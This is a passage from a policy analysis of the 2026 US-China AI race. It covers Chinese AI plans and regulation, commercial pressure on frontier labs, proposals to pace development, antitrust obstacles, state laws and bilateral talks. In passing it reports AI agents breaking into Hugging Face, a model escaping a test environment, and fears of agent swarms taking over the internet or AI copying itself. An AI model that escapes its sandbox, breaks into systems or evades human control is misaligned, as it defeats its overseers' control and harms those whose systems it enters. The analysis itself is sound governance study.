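Chinese plans put more weight on using AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counted 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan. He says the government aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and that the United States has no equivalent. He attributes China's interest in robots partly to its population, which has shrunk for four years in a row. He also says that youth unemployment of about 19% makes officials nervous about what angry young people might do with powerful AI.

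Party writers describe the technology in similarly practical terms. The Hongqi Wengao essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) calls AI a new "tool of production" and dismisses both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao judges AI by what it does for the rest of the economy. When Trump renamed AI, Jiang replied that a new name would not fix the technology's weak effect on productivity outside the information technology sector.

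China also gives much of its AI away. In September, VandeHei found that Chinese companies made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. Xi promoted open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and cast China as the champion of a new global AI order, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). A year earlier, three days after the American Action Plan came out, China published its own plan for global AI governance, which called for international cooperation and help for developing countries.

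American critics are more suspicious of China's motives. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that open-weight release is a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent on Chinese models. The committee compared it to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks, which Congress later had to pay to remove.

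If the committee is right, China is competing hard for users and influence, which is close to what the Action Plan means by the largest ecosystem. The two governments' declared aims therefore overlap most in the contest over whose models the world uses. Neither has publicly committed to reaching superintelligence first regardless of the consequences.

### Does China want superintelligence too?

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, rejects the contrast between American ambition and Chinese pragmatism. Xi urged scientists in 2018 to venture into the unexplored frontiers of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to seize the advantage in AI. The city of Beijing has backed an institute devoted to AGI since 2020, and other local governments have since funded AGI competitions and offered subsidies. Johnson argues that deploying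 AI widely and doing frontier research support each other, because deployment brings in money and political legitimacy while frontier research frees China from foreign technology.

Much of this depends on how one reads Chinese documents. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and the passages he quotes from the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 are about agents and foundation models. The Chinese phrase for AGI is also ambiguous. Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that in 2017 one could safely read it as "general-purpose AI". That reading does not fit the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which calls for exploring paths to AGI and lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models.

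Johnson's case has therefore become stronger since he made it, though Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and officials want AI to solve many nearer-term problems.

Chinese researchers also often mean something different by AGI. American laboratories mostly expect to reach it by having AI write the code for better AI. Many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence needs a body. They envision a model that perceives its surroundings, predicts what will happen, acts through a robot and learns from the result. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found leading state-funded institutes exploring this route. Qian suspects that scarcity contributes to this view, because a country short of chips but rich in factories has reason to prefer a theory in which factories matter. If the theory is right,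 progress would be slower and a sudden, decisive lead less likely.

Some Chinese companies are blunter. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). However, jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than in superintelligence.

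Some of this is marketing. Z.ai's chief executive set out his route to AGI shortly before the company went public. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". She advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first specify what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

So at least one large Chinese company has announced that it wants superintelligence, and the central government wants to explore AGI among many other things. Johnson cites no document in which Beijing plans to be the first to build superintelligence to dominate other countries.

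### A story that can make itself true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans constructed the race narrative, though he does not deny that China competes in AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he doubts that China is acting on that possibility.

Rendall and colleagues add that states guarded their technology far more closely in the nuclear arms race than they do with AI. They also argue that technology companies gain from the story of a race. These companies do much of the lobbying, know more about AI than officials do, and profit from policies that favour them. Earlier industries and armed services with the same inside knowledge and self-interest exaggerated foreign threats too.

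The belief that the two countries are racing could become self-fulfilling. If American officials conclude that China is racing, they might cut regulation and restrict what China can buy. Chinese officials might take this as an attempt to hold their country back and put more money into frontier research and domestic chips. American officials would then point to that spending as proof that they were right.

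Some evidence suggests that the middle steps have already happened. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that American containment helped turn China from a fast follower into a country at the technological frontier. The essay in Hongqi Wengao likewise observes that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and it treats moving from following to leading as a central problem for Chinese AI. In November, Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, blamed unilateral export controls for eroding trust between the great powers, which has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

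But American pressure cannot fully explain China's ambitions in AI. Xi was already calling for frontier breakthroughs in 2018, four years before Washington imposed sweeping controls on AI chips. Talk of a race may have accelerated those ambitions, and perhaps made them more confrontational, but it did not create them.

The nuclear comparison also weakened during 2026. The American order against Anthropic's two best models and the Chinese talks about keeping top models from foreigners both point to the kind of technology control that Rendall and colleagues would expect in a real race, although neither comes close to the secrecy of a weapons programme.

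### What public aims can hide

A sceptic can accept all of this and still prepare for a race, because public statements are poor evidence of what laboratories are building. Qian gives the best examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced a system that feeds its own experience back into its training and had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Both look like steps towards what Americans call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but neither laboratory used the term. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating software work is useful whatever one believes about AGI, so a laboratory can end up in the race without intending to.

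Military work is harder to judge. The House committee's report includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyberspace force, but a further annex is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence is. A link between an AI company and an army's hackers would be worrying in itself, but armies can want AI for cyber operations without seeking superintelligence, and the Pentagon also buys AI from American companies.

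China's open-weight releases are some evidence against a large secret programme, because a government that expected its best models to decide the balance of power would probably not let companies release them for its rival to use. This evidence is limited because laboratories may be withholding better models.

A government can also change its mind. Qian quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance. He feared what would happen if it became convinced late, because latecomers have to pay more to catch up. China would have some advantages, including its electricity supply. VandeHei cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. But China's chips remain inferior, so Beijing could adopt a new aim much faster than it could act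 on it. That delay would give Washington some warning if it noticed the change.

American aims can shift as well. In September Trump dismissed calls for guardrails, but on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, he said they would "do some joint guardrails". Observers in Beijing have as much trouble inferring American aims from these statements as observers in Washington have inferring Chinese aims from a Five-Year Plan.

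### What China's AI rules are for

Domestic law is better evidence of a government's priorities than speeches, because it imposes burdens on companies. Over the past four years, China has introduced AI regulations that Sheehan calls the most extensive and detailed in the world. Their system of registration and testing relies on technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together.

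China's early rules protected existing censorship. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to register services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could build a very dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them.

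Later rules use the same tools for other purposes. Sheehan's examples are a scheme that labels what AI produces from start to finish, tight limits on chatbots that act as companions, and the first safeguards for agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot.

The agent rules come closest to addressing frontier safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes guidelines from May 2026 that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, a term that probably refers more to everyday failures than to an AI that resists all correction.

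The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, has addressed that larger danger in guidance. Its September 2024 safety framework did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A version released a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Officials are also studying a broader AI law.

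VandeHei's claim that China "doesn't get spooked" by rogue AI is therefore too strong, though he is right that the government worries more about its own survival. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September of AI's threat to "political security, institutional security and ideological security". The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

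The tone has been changing. Qing Yuan warned in November that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that it may be only the journal's own view. Qing Yuan did not call for a slowdown in the article. Zhong Yan (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* on the journal's website after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zhong Yan accepted that loss of control was a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

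China's binding rules deal mainly with what public AI services produce and how people use them, while the gravest risks from frontier AI are discussed mostly in guidance, speeches and journals. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese models need such scrutiny as much as American ones do. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

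Sheehan observes that these regulations did not dramatically slow innovation. This counts against the common American argument that safety rules would give China the lead, since China built up its AI industry while regulating it. It does not prove that frontier safety measures would be a light burden, because checking a chatbot's answers and labelling its pictures is much less demanding than holding back a finished model for months. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, either. Still, a government that already registers and tests models could add tests for dangerous abilities more easily than one that has to build the system from nothing.

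### Room to bargain, and reasons to race anyway

Washington cares most about leading in frontier AI, while Beijing seems to care more about spreading AI through its economy, keeping political control and having a say in international rules. Governments with different priorities can trade concessions. Washington might, for example, give China a larger part in writing technical standards if those standards included tests for loss of control of AI systems.

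Sheehan warns against one such trade, in which China would offer more safety work in return for looser American chip controls. He argues that keeping advanced AI safe is a problem that keeps changing, and that a country that worked on it only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. His objection is weaker when the concession is a single act that others can see, such as keeping the weights of one dangerous model private.

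A state's aims are a political condition, but its rival's difficulty in knowing them is closer to a structural limit, and that difficulty can produce a race that neither side wants. In the earlier worked example, with C at 2.5, pausing gains a state 0.025 if its rival also pauses and loses it 0.0425 if the rival races. A state should therefore race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above about 37%. Johnson and Qian both read Chinese policy carefully, yet two American officials, one who trusted Johnson and one who trusted Qian, could easily end up on opposite sides of that threshold.

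Even a precaution can wrongly make a country seem more likely to be racing. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models because terrorists might misuse them, Washington would see China withholding its most advanced AI, which China would also do if it were starting to race.

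## How far does commercial pressure drive the race?

Companies usually decide when to train and sell a frontier model, and they would have reasons to hurry even if the US and Chinese governments stopped caring which country was ahead. If commercial pressure causes most of the hurry, a government could reduce it at home without needing a rival's agreement.

### From spending to speed

A developer pays for chips, data centres and training runs long before a model earns anything. The International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn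 a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On those figures, it spent about $21 billion in three months.

OpenAI can recover that money only if customers choose its models, and many business customers can switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code. Its recent results are consistent with this. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra while a model from Anthropic led the rankings. Over the next two months its annualised revenue stayed at roughly $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although the company says it is growing rapidly. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic had by then made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Two months at one company are weak evidence, since prices and marketing also affect customers' choices.

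A slow company may lose staff as well. Leading firms poach researchers with pay packages worth millions of dollars, and an ambitious researcher may prefer the laboratory with the best model. But staff can also leave a company they consider reckless. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped set off the debate about AI regulation in September.

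Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks recruitment can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". His evidence is his own recollection, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

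These incentives turn into a race because each company has to guess what the others will do. A company that delays alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all delayed, their ranking would hardly change. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter acknowledging that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios adds that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that about a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A slowdown would therefore alarm many voters outside the AI industry, as well as the politicians who need their votes.

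Commercial pressure makes caution harder but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic recently delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic could do this more easily than most companies because it was ahead and making money. Waiting is harder for a company that loses almost $11 billion in a quarter.

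### What safety policies say about rivals

Companies have written their fear of falling behind competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In the April 2025 revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

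Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one company has released an unprotected model that can help build a weapon, a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants that help already has it. Each company could meet the condition in turn, and the public would end up with several unprotected models. The promise of a public acknowledgement is more useful, because rivals and regulators would at least learn that standards had begun to slip.

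Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a pledge to stop training if a model reached a certain level of capability, unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. The new version included an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in its July revision. The company argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive, quoted in Semafor, said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

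*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's other changes. Some demanding measures, including a high standard of protection against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry instead of promises by Anthropic. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to publish assessments of its overall risk, and to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. Under the policy, a rival's conduct can now raise Anthropic's standards as well as excuse the company from stopping.

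These clauses make sense for each company individually. A laboratory that stopped for good would lose its influence over the others, and its researchers might move to a less careful employer. But a pledge also reassures competitors, and it reassures them less if it depends on what they do. If OpenAI and Anthropic each expect the other to keep going, neither company's policy gives the other a reason to stop.

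### China as an argument against rules at home

Rivalry with China also gives companies an argument against regulation. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Abiri (2025) quotes both statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls the idea behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

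In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The ban did not become law, but any government could easily use the same reasoning. If the United States drops a safeguard for fear of China, and China then does the same for fear of the United States, both are less safe and neither has gained an advantage. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that officials and companies in both countries have used the race to argue against regulation.

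Abiri says the argument succeeds because it serves companies, which want freedom from oversight, and politicians, who want a simple story. This fits what Rendall and colleagues say about technology firms' interest in a race. The argument could still be true, since a company can have a selfish reason to mention a real danger. OpenAI's later conduct fits this explanation less well. By the summer of 2026, it was asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, even though China had become a stronger competitor.

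### Companies ask for limits

The change came after several alarming results. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Hugging Face break-in followed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

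Employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leo Gao, another OpenAI employee, compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

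Amodei wanted to begin sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
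2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Seven months after one of its executives questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense, Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, letting evaluators in. This is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, which may explain why the company was willing to act alone.

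Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Better audits would help, but they would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

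In November Amodei therefore proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs or releases. The newest idea is to limit how fast AI can improve itself by having a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new model before using it to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

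At its recent rate, OpenAI spends roughly $14 billion to $20 billion in 60 to 90 days. Waiting that long would cost a company less than this, because it could keep selling its existing models and use the time for safety work. The amount still shows why few companies would wait that long alone.

Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have instead proposed limiting how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, also quote Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft: "there is no path forward without regulation". Not every company agrees. Parekh says that Amodei and Jensen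 Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, have been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells chips to many of the competitors, so it has less to fear from a race among them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but companies that build many small custom models cannot.

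A law's effect depends heavily on which companies it covers. New York's law on frontier developers, for instance, applies its main duties only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every start-up from them. But VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

Rules could also favour one large laboratory over another. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and a compulsory wait between generations of models might help the leader keep its place. But OpenAI supported the proposal, although Karpf thinks Anthropic was beating it, and Anthropic was willing to delay its own work before any law required it. Both facts count against the suspicion that the proposal was selfish. A selfish motive would be a reason to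 draft the law carefully, and perhaps to exclude Anthropic's lawyers from the drafting, but it would not affect whether the wait makes AI safer.

Sacks's view has prevailed in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks of appeals had produced no new laws. This may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Trump could veto what they pass.

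### Why the companies cannot simply agree

American antitrust law stands in the way of an agreement between AI laboratories to slow down, even if their heads all want one. The law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

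Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of big business also object to the request, and Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

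In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption by Congress, and one recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. But many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can, for example, issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Shared test methods are probably much easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared release date.

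Even a full exemption would only make an agreement legal, without ensuring that companies kept it. A company could promise to wait and secretly use its new model to develop the next one, and competitors would not see this until the next model appeared. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this if every company let them in. A newcomer could also stay out of the agreement and take the customers that its members gave up.

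A statute deals with both problems, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired, and a government can punish any that cheat. Amodei himself concludes, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### The rules America already has

The federal government has intervened without a statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the government held back GPT-5.6 and, until 1 July, Anthropic's two best models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice.

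A licence could relieve the pressure if each company knew that its rivals had to pass the same test. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so a company that the government holds back cannot tell whether a competitor would be treated the same way. Checks before release also miss the part of the race that worries Amodei most, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months without releasing it.

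*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares three US states' frontier AI laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give more detail on those two states' laws.

| State | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
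|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws set the same minimum for every large developer, which makes it harder to win business by skipping safety paperwork. They do much less to slow developers down. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is what OpenAI spent about every six minutes in the third quarter. No company will delay a model by two months to avoid that fine, although an embarrassing audit or a public report of an accident might hurt it more.

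### Would foreign rivals gain?

American law cannot delay a Chinese company's training run in Hangzhou, though it can restrict what the company sells in the United States. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a slowdown at home would let China take the lead in AI, as its open-weight models are catching up.

Abiri argues that leads in AI are too short to justify sacrificing safety, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because if the United States is only slightly ahead, a 90-day wait could be enough to lose the lead. The figures weaken the case for a reckless race to permanent dominance, but they don't show that waiting carries little risk.

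Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental law, and one review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Requirements to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit probably resemble those rules, and China has built its AI industry while regulating it. A compulsory wait is different because it delays companies that are competing on speed. No American law has yet imposed one on the whole industry, so nobody has measured its effect, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short and too recent to settle the question.

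Amodei proposes combining slower development with strict export controls on chips, so that the United States can use some of its lead to work on safety. That works only if the lead is long enough and the controls hold. Anthropic also stands to gain from measures against Chinese competitors. In August, Willison noted that the company had called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which those competitors use to learn from its models.

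The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how far a national law alone could go. Suppose six equal companies, three in each country, could build superintelligence. Each project carries the same 15% risk of catastrophe, and the winner gets everything. After a joint pause, each company has a one-in-six chance of winning later. A company keeps the pause only if a catastrophe is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a safe win is good ((0.85 − 1/6)/0.15).

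Now suppose that an American law lets Washington decide for all three American companies. Washington counts a win by any of them as its own, so it has an even chance of winning after a pause. If it would break the pause with a single project, its threshold falls to about 2.3, as in the contest between two equal states, because the American companies no longer race each other. Each Chinese company still has a threshold of 4.6, which only Beijing can lower, by binding its own companies in the same way. The two governments could pass separate national laws without signing an agreement, but each would need some reason to believe that the other was enforcing its law.

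## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and why did it change?

The United States and China have competed over AI for years, but how much they cooperate has varied widely. Their officials met to discuss AI once in 2024, then not again for more than two years. In 2026 their presidents met three times, started an AI dialogue and agreed on the incident channel. Anarchy, the lack of a world government, was constant throughout, so it alone can't explain why cooperation stopped and then resumed.

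### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. China sent officials from the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania. Neither side brought much technical expertise.

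That November, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Twenty months later, Asia Society still called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. It covers only that decision, so a government could honour it and still let AI run the early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles. A president with a few minutes to respond might have little other information.

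The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing by generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. Staffing is probably only part of the reason. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing frontier models, has plenty of technical knowledge, but in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Trump also escalated a trade war with China in 2025, and even well-qualified negotiators would have struggled to keep AI talks going during it.

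### How the talks resumed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). AI was a small part of the meeting. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but by July Washington had issued no matching statement. China may have wanted the talks more, or may only have been more eager to announce them.

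The rivalry continued despite the friendly summit. Around the time of the visit, the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

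Officials resumed AI talks in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and Bessent for the United States. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent said afterwards he wanted both governments to agree on the main risks, and gave out-of-control AI agents and non-state actors as examples.

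Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly and colleagues wrote on the day the summit ended that it had produced no formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and the incident channel. The governments would hold the dialogue again by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes the Chinese statement on these results as a single page, light on details.

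The Trump administration can use the dialogue as an alternative to global rules on AI, while Beijing wants both. Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but also wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

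### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In a television interview the next day, Bessent gave the most specific account of what they agreed. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

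These are different promises, because the first would apply to a drone choosing a target during a battle, while the last would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who approves a long list of targets without time to check any of them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

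Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi calls for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry recorded Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism.

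Trump said on the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. This is consistent with Bessent's account, because a promise between two countries is not global regulation. The Chinese accounts do not contradict Bessent either, since keeping AI under human control would naturally include weapons. But Xi's general principle is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement, in which both presidents affirmed the same specific point. It is safer to treat the military pledge as the American understanding of a conversation unless Beijing confirms it.

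Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement, EconoTimes reported. The dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Russia to join the Lima statement.

### The November session

The AI dialogue's next session was due in November. By 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. On 24 November, Abiri, writing for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the session as scheduled. By 5 December, there appeared to be no public account of a session.

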